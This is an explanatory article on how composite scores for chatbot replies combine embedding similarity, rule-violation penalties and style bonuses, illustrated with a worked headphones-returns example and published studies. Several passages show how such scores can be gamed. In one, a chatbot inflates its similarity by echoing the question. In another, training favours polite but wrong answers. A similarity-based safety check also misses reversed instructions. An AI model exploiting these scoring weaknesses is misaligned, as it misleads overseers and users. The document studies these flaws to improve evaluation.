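# Composite scores for chatbot replies: combining meaning similarity, rule penalties and style bonuses to approximate human judgement

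## What a composite score measures and how it is used

A composite score rates a chatbot's reply, or a whole conversation, with one number computed from several measurements, called components. A typical score starts with how close the reply's meaning is to that of a target text, subtracts points for broken rules, such as a ban on insults, and adds a little for style, such as politeness. The designer multiplies each component by a weight, a number that sets how much the component counts, and adds up the results. The total is meant to approximate how people would judge the reply, because asking them takes time and money. It is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the quality that people care about.

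### Why dialogue is hard to score

Conversation allows a wider range of good answers than translation, where the source text limits what a correct version may contain. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two friends planning an evening, one of whom suggests a film. The reply recorded in the paper's data turns the idea down in favour of something active, while a chatbot's reply accepts it and mentions that a film about Turing is out. Both replies are sensible, but they have no words in common, so BLEU, a measure borrowed from machine translation that counts shared word sequences, gives the chatbot's reply a score of zero. A measure of meaning would not solve this problem, because one reply rejects the suggestion and the other accepts it.

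In *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs*, Lee, Lee and Gan (2025) had five language models continue the same conversations. In one conversation, a speaker announces discount tickets for a honeymoon package but breaks off before naming the place. The five continuations give different destinations (the Maldives, Japan, Fiji, Bali and Hawaii), and nothing said earlier makes one better than another.

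Some requests allow more varied replies than others. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, contrast asking what kind of salads someone likes with asking how to make a Caesar salad. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write two answers to each of 100 open-ended questions and two continuations for each of 100 turns from their own task-centred dialogues. GPT-4o then judged the content similar in 74% of the open-ended pairs and 93% of the task-centred pairs. The gap is believable, but the percentages themselves deserve some caution because the same model wrote and judged both answers in each pair. Two people might well differ more than one model sampled twice.

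People also judge a reply as a whole, whereas a composite score approximates their judgement by adding up separate measurements. In pilot studies, Subasic and her colleagues' annotators found it hard to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, because a reply either made sense in the conversation or did not. People judge longer conversations as a whole too. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, point out that a chatbot can give a series of acceptable replies and still be a poor conversation partner, because repetition and self-contradiction only show up over many turns. They also cite psychological work on how people form overall impressions, in which the first and last things heard weigh more than the middle.

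### Human ratings and reference replies

A composite score is meant to imitate human ratings. Some researchers ask people to score replies, often from 1 to 5. Others show people two replies or two conversations and ask which is better. Scoring requires fewer judgements and can describe one system on its own, but one person may give a 4 where another gives a 3, and standards change from one study to the next. Pairwise choices avoid part of that problem but require many more comparisons.

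Smith and colleagues compared five ways of collecting crowdworkers' judgements of chatbots and found that none was best overall. Choosing between two replies after every message worked well when the systems clearly differed in how their replies fitted the context, as with models trained on different data. Choosing between two finished conversations was better for differences that emerge only over several turns, such as average reply length. Rating one system at a time worked comparatively well when the two systems differed mainly in size. A claim that a score agrees with human judgement is therefore incomplete without a description of what people were asked.

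Human raters do not fully agree with one another. Subasic and colleagues collected five ratings for each reply, on separate scales for content, style and reasonableness, and all five raters agreed in only about a quarter of cases.

Automatic measures usually compare a chatbot's reply with a reference reply, which a person has written or approved for the same point in the conversation. To compare their meanings, a language model turns each reply into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with related meanings tend to have embeddings that lie close together. The cosine similarity of the two replies is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and equals 1 when both embeddings point in the same direction.

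Replies can also be scored without a reference. *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition whose baseline had two ingredients, one of which was the cosine similarity between a reply and the message just before it. With this method, nobody has to write references, and different replies can score well, as the five honeymoon destinations require. But it measures whether a reply stays on topic more than whether it is right, so a reply that repeated the customer's question word for word would get a perfect 1.

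### The formula and a worked example

In its simplest form the composite score of a reply is

S = a · similarity − b · penalty + c · style

The similarity term is the cosine similarity between the reply and the reference reply. For ordinary sentences, this is mostly between 0 and 1, though it can be slightly negative. The penalty term rates the reply, sometimes together with the conversation so far, from 0 (no breach found) to 1 (a clear breach). This number can come from a list of forbidden words or from a classifier, a model trained to sort texts into categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic". The style term scores the reply's manner from 0 to 1. The letters a, b and c are the weights.

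The following example and its figures are invented, and later sections use them again. A customer asks a shop whether she can return headphones she has already opened. The shop's policy allows this only if they are faulty, and the reference reply says so. Of three candidate replies, Reply A gives the correct rule bluntly, without a greeting. Reply B thanks her warmly but wrongly tells her that she can return opened headphones. Reply C gives the correct rule but insults her. The weights are a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1.

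| Reply | Similarity | Penalty | Style | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, blunt | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.420 − 0.006 + 0 | 0.414 |
| B: polite, wrong | 0.85 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.510 − 0.015 + 0.100 | 0.595 |
| C: correct, insulting | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.480 − 0.270 + 0.050 | 0.260 |

The penalty drops reply C to last place, but reply B, which is wrong, still ranks first, 0.181 ahead of the correct reply A. The politeness bonus accounts for 0.100 of that lead, but B would still lead by 0.495 to 0.414 without the style term. The formula has no term for whether a reply is true, and the problem starts with similarity. Reply B can share its topic, vocabulary and most of its sentence structure with the reference and differ only in the condition that matters to the customer, while a curt correct answer has less text in common with the reference.

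*Evaluating LLM Dialogue Quality* (Jaima and Yongsiriwit, May 2026) compares human replies from 26,232 insurance exchanges with replies to the same customer messages from a language model run through the software Ollama. The study measured cosine similarity with Sentence-BERT, a model that produces sentence embeddings, and toxicity with a BERT-based classifier, as well as insurance vocabulary and fluency. In one exchange, a customer asks what her payment is. The human agent answers that no payment is due until September, while the chatbot thanks her for getting in touch and states a premium of $123.45. The chatbot's reply has a similarity of 0.539 and the human's 0.219, because each reply is compared with the customer's question.

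Jaima and Yongsiriwit report their four measures side by side and do not add them up. Adding them with the weights from the headphones example, leaving out style, would give the chatbot's answer about 0.29 and the human's about 0.13. The classifier would not help, because it rates both replies as harmless and scores the courteous chatbot slightly higher, at 0.103 against the human's 0.008. They do not check any of the measures against human ratings, which they leave to future work.

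### From task success to rubrics

Composite scores are older than today's chatbots. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) modelled the performance of spoken dialogue systems as task success minus penalties for things such as the length of the dialogue, with weights derived from user satisfaction. This approach suits a train timetable service, where the caller either gets the right train or does not, but a system built for small talk has no such task to complete.

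Amazon met this difficulty when it launched the Alexa Prize, a competition in which sixteen university teams built "socialbots" to chat with the public about sport, politics and other popular subjects. Users who asked for a chat reached a random bot, without being told which, and afterwards rated how they felt about speaking with it again on a scale of one to five stars. In *On Evaluating and Comparing Conversational Agents*, Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues describe the framework Amazon used to rank the entries. Stars alone seemed too coarse to them because, in user studies, people gave several bots the same number of stars and still had a clear order of preference among them.

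The framework has ten measures. Three are average ratings, one each from all users, frequent users and recruited evaluators who were asked specifically about engagement. Another is the share of replies that annotators found incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate. The other six describe the conversations: their median duration and number of turns, how evenly a bot covers different subjects, how long it stays on one, the size of its topical vocabulary and how often topics come up.

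Venkatesh and colleagues tried several ways of combining the ten measures. The simplest ranked the bots on each measure and summed the ranks, with or without weights, but this treats a negligible difference like a real one. In the "winners circle" version, a bot earns 1 on a measure if it comes within the margin of error of the two bots with the best user ratings, and 0 otherwise, and its total is the sum of these marks. In their sample table, two bots score the full 10 and the next one scores 5. Another variant uses the top two bots on each measure as the benchmark.

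The unified score had a correlation of 0.66 with user ratings and 0.70 with those of frequent users, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall exactly together. Venkatesh and colleagues consider this strong enough for the score to serve as a proxy for user ratings, but part of the agreement is built in, because some of the components are user ratings and the winners-circle rule automatically gives full marks to the two bots that users liked best. Several components also correlated more strongly with user ratings on their own. The error rate had a correlation of −0.88 and median duration 0.81, whereas vocabulary size had almost none, at 0.07. Giving weak and strong measures equal weight may have lowered the unified score's correlation, and turning every measure into a 1 or a 0 discards information. However, Amazon wanted a broader picture of the bots than the star ratings gave, and a score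 that matched those ratings perfectly would not have provided one.

Combining measures became common practice. In the competition that Zhang and colleagues describe, nine teams submitted automatic measures of dialogue quality, and the three that agreed best with human ratings on unseen data all combined several sub-measures. Their average correlations with those ratings were only about 0.3, compared with 0.18 for the baseline.

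What has changed most since then is the components. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score a text or to check it against a criterion, and a rubric is a written list of such criteria, often weighted. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the basic form of a rubric score as

r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

Here x is the user's message, y is the reply, cₖ is the k-th criterion, s is the reply's mark on that criterion and wₖ is its weight. This is the same weighted sum as before with more terms, and a penalty is a criterion with a negative weight. The advantage is that a criterion can cover anything one can put into words. Some systems apply one fixed set of principles to every message, while others use a new rubric for each. A rubric for the headphones question could include the line "states that only faulty pairs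 can go back", which tests for what the three-term formula misses. This works only if someone thinks to include that line and the judge applies it correctly.

### Three uses of the same number

Composite scores are most familiar as a way to compare systems, by scoring many replies from each and comparing the averages. Averaging largely cancels out random errors on single replies, but not a consistent bias, such as one towards long and courteous answers. Systems that people easily tell apart can also have similar averages. Zhang and colleagues collected replies from three chatbots to several hundred abusive messages and scored them with BERTScore, which uses embeddings to match the words of a reply to those of a reference. The chatbots averaged 0.832, 0.836 and 0.831. When seven annotators compared pairs of replies to a sample of the messages, the chatbots won 17.9%, 44.3% and 27.3% of their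 comparisons, respectively.

A system can also use a score to choose among candidate replies while the user waits. Lee and colleagues have a small language model write five different replies to the same conversation. A second model, trained on annotators' choices between pairs of replies, scores each one, and the system sends the reply with the highest score. A composite score can be used in the same way. Errors in individual scores don't average out here, because each user receives only the chosen reply. In the headphones example, the customer would read reply B and go to the shop. There is also no reference reply to a question that has just come in, so the similarity term must compare each candidate with something else, such as the customer's message or a passage from the returns policy.

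The third use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces replies, each reply gets a number called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make replies like the highly rewarded ones more likely. This requires only the reward, not an example of a correct reply. Rubric scores now often serve as that reward. Shan and Shao describe the usual arrangement, in which the procedure maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model's original behaviour.

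The score's accuracy matters most in training, because training changes what the model writes. A comparison leaves the replies unchanged, and selection can only pick from replies the model has already written. If a warm but mistaken answer scores 0.595 and a blunt but correct one scores 0.414, training will favour warm mistakes over blunt accuracy. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target.

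## Measuring similarity of meaning with embeddings

In the headphones example, the reply with the wrong rule scores highest on similarity, the component with the largest weight. This happens because of how a program reduces two texts to one number.

### From text to score

A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. In current models, layers then adjust each vector based on the words around it, so that "bank" gets different numbers in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans. The model then combines the token vectors into one vector for the whole text, for instance by averaging them. This vector is the text's embedding, and it usually contains hundreds or thousands of numbers.

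The cosine similarity of two embeddings A and B is

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the vectors position by position and adding the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has a length of √(9 + 16) = 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling the first vector to (6, 8) doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the cosine stays at 0.96. The cosine depends only on the vectors' directions. Its lowest possible value is −1, for vectors that point in opposite directions.

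### Averages, extremes and word matching

Older measures use one fixed vector per word, which a program such as Word2Vec computes from the words that appear near it. Liu and colleagues describe three ways to score the similarity of two texts using word vectors. One of these, the embedding average, takes the mean of the word vectors in each text and compares the two means. This ignores word order, so "the shop owes the customer" and "the customer owes the shop" have a cosine similarity of exactly 1.

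Vector extrema keeps the value furthest from zero in each position across a text's word vectors. If a text has two words with the vectors (0.2, −0.9) and (0.5, 0.3), the average is (0.35, −0.3) and the extrema vector is (0.5, −0.9). Common words occur in many contexts and tend to have values near zero, so the extremes come mostly from the more informative words.

Greedy matching pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the cosines, without using a vector for the whole text. It then does the same in the other direction and takes the mean of the two results. *Machine Reading Comprehension for Answer Re-Ranking in Customer Support Chatbots* (Hardalov, Koychev and Nakov, 2019) uses all three measures to compare a chatbot's replies with the answers Apple's support staff gave on Twitter.

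*BERTScore* (2019) applies the same matching idea to token vectors that depend on context. With m tokens in the reply, n in the reference and sᵢⱼ as the cosine between reply token i and reference token j, the formulas, which *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025) sets out, are

P = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ  R = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ sᵢⱼ  F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision, P, is low when the reply includes things that aren't in the reference. Recall, R, is low when the reply leaves things out. Suppose the reference is "You can return them if faulty" and the reply is "You can return them". If the four shared words match at 0.95 and the best matches for "if" and "faulty" are only 0.40, precision is 0.95, recall is 0.77 and F1 is 0.85. Leaving out the only condition that matters to the customer lowers the score by just a tenth of a point. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues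 (2022) also found, in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, that cosines from BERT understate how similar frequent words are, compared with human judgements.

A sentence encoder such as Sentence-BERT is the usual choice today. Training it on pairs of texts moves the embeddings of related texts closer together and others further apart, so the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two whole texts reflects how related the texts are.

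### A reference, a message or a document

The meaning of a high similarity value depends on what the designer compares the reply with. If the comparison is with a reference reply, a high value means that the reply resembles one approved answer in subject and, to a large extent, in wording. We can infer much less from a low value. In one of the Twitter conversations that Liu and colleagues used, someone asks how many people a stadium can hold, gets an answer and, in the recorded reply, thanks the other person for the seating information. People rated another candidate reply, "makes sense. thanks!", highly, but the embedding measures gave it a low score. In another conversation, someone says they have never felt sadder and are about to explain why. People gave the candidate reply "i'm just so happy for you" a low rating, but it scored well on the embedding measures, perhaps because the embedding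 of "happy" is close to that of "welcome", which appears in the recorded reply.

Comparing the reply with the user's message rewards staying on topic, but it can also give a perfect score to a reply that only rearranges the question. With averaged word vectors, "Can I return opened headphones?" and "I can return opened headphones" have a cosine of 1 because they contain the same words. A sentence encoder would probably place them slightly further apart, but "Only if they're faulty", which answers the question, shares almost no words with it. A chatbot trained only to raise similarity can therefore easily score well by repeating the question.

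The third option is a source document, such as the shop's returns policy. A high score then means that the reply covers the same topics as the document, whether or not the document supports what the reply says. Length also affects the score. A one-line answer is less similar to a whole page of policy than to the relevant paragraph, so designers split long texts into pieces. *SurveyLens* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this when comparing machine-written literature surveys with human ones, matching titles with titles and sections with sections.

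### The 2016 test against human ratings

Liu and colleagues asked 25 volunteers from a computer science department to rate replies from 1 (not appropriate or sensible) to 5 (very reasonable). The study used 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical help forum for Ubuntu, a computer operating system. Each conversation had five candidate replies: one drawn at random, two picked from past conversations by retrieval systems, one written by a neural network and one written by a person. The researchers excluded two volunteers whose ratings agreed too little with the others'.

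They then calculated Spearman correlations, which compare how two measures rank the same items.

| Measure compared with human ratings | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding average | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Vector extrema | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Greedy matching | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| BLEU on single words and word pairs | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| One half of the raters with the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

On Ubuntu, none of the automatic measures' correlations differs reliably from zero. On Twitter, the embedding measures did worse than plain word counting. These results are poor, since a fifth of the replies were random and any useful measure should have ranked those lowest. However, the bottom row makes the gap look larger than it is, because it compares averages over about a dozen raters, which cancel out individual differences. Single volunteers agreed only moderately. A hundred replies per source is also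 a small sample.

The same measures had clearly separated the competing systems. On Ubuntu, the embedding average gave a neural retrieval system 0.650 and two simpler ones 0.536 and 0.571, with margins of error of 0.003. These narrow margins show that the measure gives stable results, but not that people would agree with them.

Embeddings of whole sentences do not always do better than averaged word vectors, although Liu and colleagues expected them to. *BenGER* (2026) compared automatic measures with human grades for 45 answers to German law problems. Sentence-embedding similarity correlated with the grades at 0.32, while BLEU, which measures word overlap, correlated at 0.70. The graders worked from a model solution, which favours measures of shared wording, and part of the word-overlap result reflects answer length. Still, legal answers depend on exact terms, and an embedding that places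 related terms close together makes them harder to tell apart.

### Crowded and arbitrary values

A cosine of 0.8 may be high for one encoder and low for another. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, looked at sentence pairs that people had rated between 0 and 0.2 for similarity, meaning almost or entirely unrelated. Most of the encoders gave these pairs values between 0.2 and 0.8, and the widely used E5 family gave them values between 0.6 and 1. The values still rose with the human ratings, so an encoder with a narrow range can rank pairs well enough. The narrow range becomes a problem when the designer sets a fixed pass mark or adds the value to something else. If every reply scores between 0.75 and 0.95, a weight of 0.6 lets similarity shift the total by at most 0.12, hardly more than the politeness bonus of 0.10. This is one reason to rescale components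 before combining them.

Crowding often arises because an encoder packs much of the variation between texts into a few positions of the vector, a property called anisotropy. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested nineteen similarity formulas on nineteen encoders, counting an encoder as crowded if a single position held more than 1% of the total variance. The best alternative to cosine improved the correlation with the correct labels by an average of 0.001 on the ten well-spread encoders and 0.055 on the nine crowded ones. Removing the dominant directions from the crowded encoders' vectors restored most of cosine's lost performance. Most encoders trained for comparing texts were well spread, so cosine is a sensible default for them.

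Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, make a more fundamental objection. They study linear models of the kind used to recommend films, which predict whether a user will like an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. If two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), their cosine is 0. Multiplying the first number of every item vector by 10 and dividing the first number of every user vector by 10 leaves all the dot products, and therefore the model's predictions, unchanged. But the items are now (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. The data give no reason to prefer one version over the other. Steck and colleagues show that, in an extreme case, a permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0.

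This freedom depends on how the model is trained, which usually includes a penalty on large numbers. If the penalty applies to the product of the two sets of vectors, the rescaling does not change it. If it applies to each set separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which do not affect cosine, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether its cosines are the best measure of meaning. Their proof covers only linear models, and they expect, but do not show, that deep networks have similar or worse problems. One of their remedies is to train the model on cosine, as the makers of sentence encoders generally do. The objection therefore applies most to embeddings taken from a model built for another purpose. Training on cosine does not guarantee well-spread embeddings, however, since E5-Mistral, one of Parupudi's crowded encoders, was trained that way.

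### Negation and other small edits

Changing one word is often enough to reverse a sentence's meaning, whereas a faithful paraphrase can change nearly every word. Cao gives the example of "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people rated at 0.96 for similarity. He used nine encoders to compare the first sentence with the second and with its own negation. Eight gave the negation the higher cosine, and the ninth gave a tie. One of the eight, bge-base, scored the paraphrase at 0.88 and the negation at 0.96.

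In his larger test, the first sentence's negation scored as closer to it than the second sentence did in 99.27% of the pairs that people had judged dissimilar. That figure overstates the problem, because a sentence and its negation at least share a subject. Near-paraphrases are a fairer comparison, and the encoders still scored the negation as closer in almost a quarter of those cases.

In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) tested other kinds of edit with a program that turns a sentence into a diagram of who does what to whom, changes one element and writes out a new sentence. They tested 29 encoders, counting an encoder as misled when it scored the altered sentence at least as high as a true paraphrase. Replacing a word with its opposite misled the encoders in 31% of cases, adding a negation in 29%, swapping the roles ("the snake bites the tiger" becomes "the tiger bites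 the snake") in 21%, and replacing a word with a more general one ("snake" with "animal") in 9%. The encoders differed widely. On the more varied of two sets of sentences, the best scored 0.80 on a combined accuracy measure and the worst 0.34.

The most worrying results come from tests of software that acts on the cosine. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) examined a safety check meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It missed all 56 of his harmful changes. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, yet the two versions had a cosine of 0.9608. The check did even worse on changed quantities and on "must" weakened to "should" than it did on negations. Frias also tested an answer grader from LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications on language models, at its default pass mark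 of 0.8. Depending on the encoder, the grader accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers.

Frias used only ten pairs of examples for each combination of conditions, so his percentages are weak evidence of how often such errors occur elsewhere. When he compared reversals and paraphrases with the same amount of shared wording, his two best encoders scored the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of comparisons. These encoders do represent some of the difference in meaning, but in ordinary text differences in wording affect their scores much more.

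### Comparisons with LLM judges

An embedding model can rate similarity about as well as an LLM judge. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared ten large language models with 26 embedding models. On sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, the best language model scored 88.5 and the best embedding model 88.8, where 100 would mean ranking the pairs exactly as people did. Running all 37 tasks in the study cost $154 with the top language model and $0.11 with an embedding model of about the same overall quality.

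Embedding models can get these scores despite their failures on negation because of what the raters were asked to judge. On the scale that Cao quotes, two sentences score 0.6 when they are roughly equivalent but some important information differs or is missing. A careful rater could give reply B in the headphones example a 0.6. An embedding model can therefore match such ratings closely and still be a poor guide to whether an answer is right.

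A designer can ask a judge a more exact question. *Robusto-2* (2026), which compares people's and AI models' answers about driving scenes, replaced embedding similarity with a judge that first decides whether two answers are about the same thing and, if they are, whether they agree. According to the study, cosine similarity is low both for answers to different questions and for opposite answers to the same question. The negation tests suggest that opposite answers often score high instead. Either way, the designer can't tell from the score whether two answers disagree.

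Embedding similarity and an LLM judge give largely the same results on some material. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical question answering, answers that an LLM judge accepted had a mean similarity of 0.695 to the correct answer, while rejected answers averaged 0.284. Many wrong answers presumably name a different disease or drug, which changes the embedding a lot. When the models had to reconstruct a whole question, which is a longer text, the two means were closer, at 0.571 and 0.431.

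Judges make mistakes too, and their error rate depends heavily on the model and the task. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) checked its judge against people on 240 examples and reports that the two agreed closely on the kind of sentence that cosine similarity gets wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models that can run locally had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with human ratings, and both scored too generously. Larger models can have the same problem. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy, a task much like the headphones example. On correctness, the judge's agreement with human raters was 0.144 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the judge was again more lenient than the raters.

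### Repairs

The simplest way to avoid penalizing good replies that differ from the reference is to write several references and keep the highest similarity. The shop could store a curt and a friendly version of its answer, and the blunt reply A would no longer lose points for its tone. But each added reference can only raise a reply's best match, so wrong replies gain too, and nobody can list every good continuation of a casual chat. Guo and colleagues, who treat each human-written survey as one valid text among many, take the best match and count only the part above a threshold, which removes the credit for vague resemblance. With a threshold of 0.6, a match of 0.85 scores 0.25 and one of 0.55 scores nothing.

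To catch contradictions, designers can add an entailment check, a model that classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It should label the shop's rule and reply B as a contradiction, however much wording they share. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings* (2026) applies such a check to each answer and an authoritative passage, alongside embedding similarity and LLM judges.

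The evidence for entailment checks is mixed. Li and colleagues used one to filter their altered sentences, keeping only those it marked as contradictions with more than 90% confidence. Two annotators checked 200 of these and confirmed a change of meaning in at least 98%. Frias found that an entailment model distinguished faithful from unfaithful rewrites with a score of 0.831 on his first set of texts and 0.533 on a separately written set, where 0.5 is chance. The second set was small, and the uncertainty range for its score is 0.36 to 0.71. A composite score also has a harder task than a filter, because it has to rate every reply and can't discard doubtful cases.

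Other researchers try to improve how embeddings handle negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) retrains encoders on examples of negation and hedging written by a language model. Cao leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to the positions in the vector that respond most to negation. He applies these weights only to tasks where negation matters, because they reduce the influence of information needed to search for documents by topic.

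Calibration against random pairs reduces crowding. The designer computes the cosine for many randomly paired texts, takes the mean, m, and replaces each similarity s with (s − m)/(1 − m). An average random pair then scores 0 and a perfect match still scores 1. The random pairs should come from the same sort of conversation, because two replies from a headphone shop resemble each other more than two sentences from a newspaper. If m were 0.70 for bge-base, the polar bear paraphrase would drop from 0.88 to 0.60. The negation would drop from 0.96 to 0.87 and still score higher than the paraphrase, because calibration spreads the values out without changing their order.

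## Subtracting penalties for broken rules

Rescaling the similarity term does not lower reply B's score for getting the returns policy wrong. A designer can penalise such faults separately by listing what a reply must not do and subtracting points from any reply that does it. To apply these penalties, a program has to turn each rule into a number.

### From a written rule to a number

The simplest detector is a list of forbidden words or patterns. For example, a pattern that matches any run of sixteen digits can catch a reply that reveals a card number. Lists take little compute and give the same result every time, and it is easy to see which word triggered them. They suit rules about wording better than rules about meaning. The makers of C4, a large collection of web text for training language models, filtered it with a list of slurs, insults and vulgar terms. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues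 (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that this also removes harmless uses of the same words. Hateful text can also get past a list. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, quote a sentence that ties people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin without using a slur or naming any group.

To train a classifier, people label many texts as toxic or not toxic, and a model is adjusted until its output fits their labels. The model then gives each new text a number between 0 and 1. Perspective API, a widely used classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw, was trained on labelled online comments. Jigsaw defines toxic language as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. A classifier can catch insults that no list contains, but it detects only the kind of language it was trained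 to detect, so a shop with a different rule needs new labels.

An LLM judge needs only the rule itself. The designer gives it the conversation, the reply and a question such as "Does the reply insult the customer?", and tells it to answer only yes or no. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so the program can use the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answer. If "yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.08, with the rest spread over other tokens, the penalty is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. The designer can change the rule by editing a sentence. But every question requires a run of the model, and the result depends on the model and the wording of the question.

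### A probability or a fixed amount

The formula in the headphones example multiplies the detector's probability by the weight of 0.3 and subtracts the result, so the insulting reply C loses 0.270 points. The designer could instead set a threshold, say 0.5, and subtract 0.300 from every reply whose probability is above it and nothing from the others. Reply C would then lose slightly more, while replies A and B, which now lose 0.006 and 0.015, would lose nothing.

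Multiplying the 0.3 penalty by the detector's probability works well if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the replies it scores at 0.7 really break the rule. A hundred such replies lose 100 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 points in total, the same as if a perfect detector had subtracted 0.3 from each of the 70 that break the rule. Replies scored at 0.49 and 0.51 also lose nearly the same amount, whereas a threshold of 0.5 would subtract nothing from the first and 0.3 from the second.

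A threshold removes background noise. If a harmless reply scores 0.05 on each of twenty rules, adding up the probabilities gives a penalty of 1, the same as for one certain breach, while a threshold above 0.05 gives 0. But the designer has to choose the threshold, and Hartmann and colleagues recommend that companies selling moderation services give their customers better guidance on how to do so.

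Neither method measures how bad a breach is. Welbl and colleagues stress that a Perspective score of 0.7 indicates more certainty than a score of 0.5, not a worse insult. An obvious but mild rudeness can therefore lower a reply's score more than a veiled threat. To reflect severity, the designer needs separate rules with different weights, or a detector with graded labels.

### When violations are rare

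Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 replies, of which 20 break a rule. A detector catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the other replies. It therefore flags 18 violations and 49 acceptable replies, so 49 of the 67 deductions, or 73%, fall on acceptable replies.

The detector classifies 949 of the 1,000 replies correctly, an accuracy of 94.9%. A detector that never flagged anything would classify 980 correctly. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a detector when chatbots seldom break the rule, and a designer needs to know the rates of missed violations and false alarms separately.

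False flags do less damage when the score compares whole systems. The detector flags 6.7% of replies although only 2% break the rule, but the true share can be calculated from its error rates as (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02. This correction assumes that the detector has the same error rates on every system. It does not help with a single reply, which either loses the points or keeps them.

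The problem grows as the chatbot improves. If training cuts violations from 20 to 2 per 1,000 replies, the detector flags about 1.8 real violations and 50 acceptable replies, so only 3.5% of its flags are correct. Further training against this detector would mostly teach the chatbot to avoid harmless replies that set it off.

### Toxicity scores and human judgement

Welbl and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They tried three ways of making the text of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model less toxic: removing toxic documents from its training data, steering its output during generation, and sampling up to four continuations until a second classifier rated one harmless. When the model generated 25 continuations of a harmless opening passage, the chance that Perspective scored at least one above 0.5 was 44% for the original model and 1% with all three methods combined.

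At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations per version of the model. On average, the human ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so the classifier could be used to distinguish more toxic versions from less toxic ones. It was much less reliable on the individual texts it scored highest. Among continuations scored above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and after strong detoxification most of these high scores were false alarms. For toxic openings, the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and human ratings in this top range was 0.65 with the original model and 0.13 after the strictest filtering of the training data.

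Part of the disagreement comes from the human raters, whose agreement with one another was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They were unsure, for instance, whether sarcasm or a quoted insult counts as toxic. Perspective was also scoring machine-written continuations, although its developers had trained it on forum comments. Some mistakes had a trivial cause, such as a text that broke off mid-word and ended in "ass".

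Other mistakes followed a pattern. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the original model's continuations, but in 4.1% of those that Perspective flagged by scoring them above 0.5. After the strictest filtering, it appeared in 30.2% of flagged continuations. One of the researchers read 50 flagged examples and judged about a third to be false alarms, a third toxic and a third unclear. This check was rough, but it fits the usual explanation that insults in the training data often name the groups they target, so the classifier treats the name itself as a sign of toxicity.

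Dialect has a similar effect. Perspective scored 27.9% of a sample of tweets in African-American English above 0.5, against 15.4% of tweets in what the study calls White Aligned English. These figures alone do not prove an error, since the tweets could differ in content. Stronger evidence comes from a second test, in which the model continued tweets from each group. Perspective rated the continuations of the African-American English tweets as clearly more toxic, but human raters gave the two sets average scores of 0.11 and 0.10. A chatbot that picks up its user's dialect could therefore lose points for it.

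Commercial products have the same weaknesses. Hartmann and colleagues sent five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. The services relied heavily on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate speech, but missed hate expressed in coded language. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

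### What newer detectors have changed

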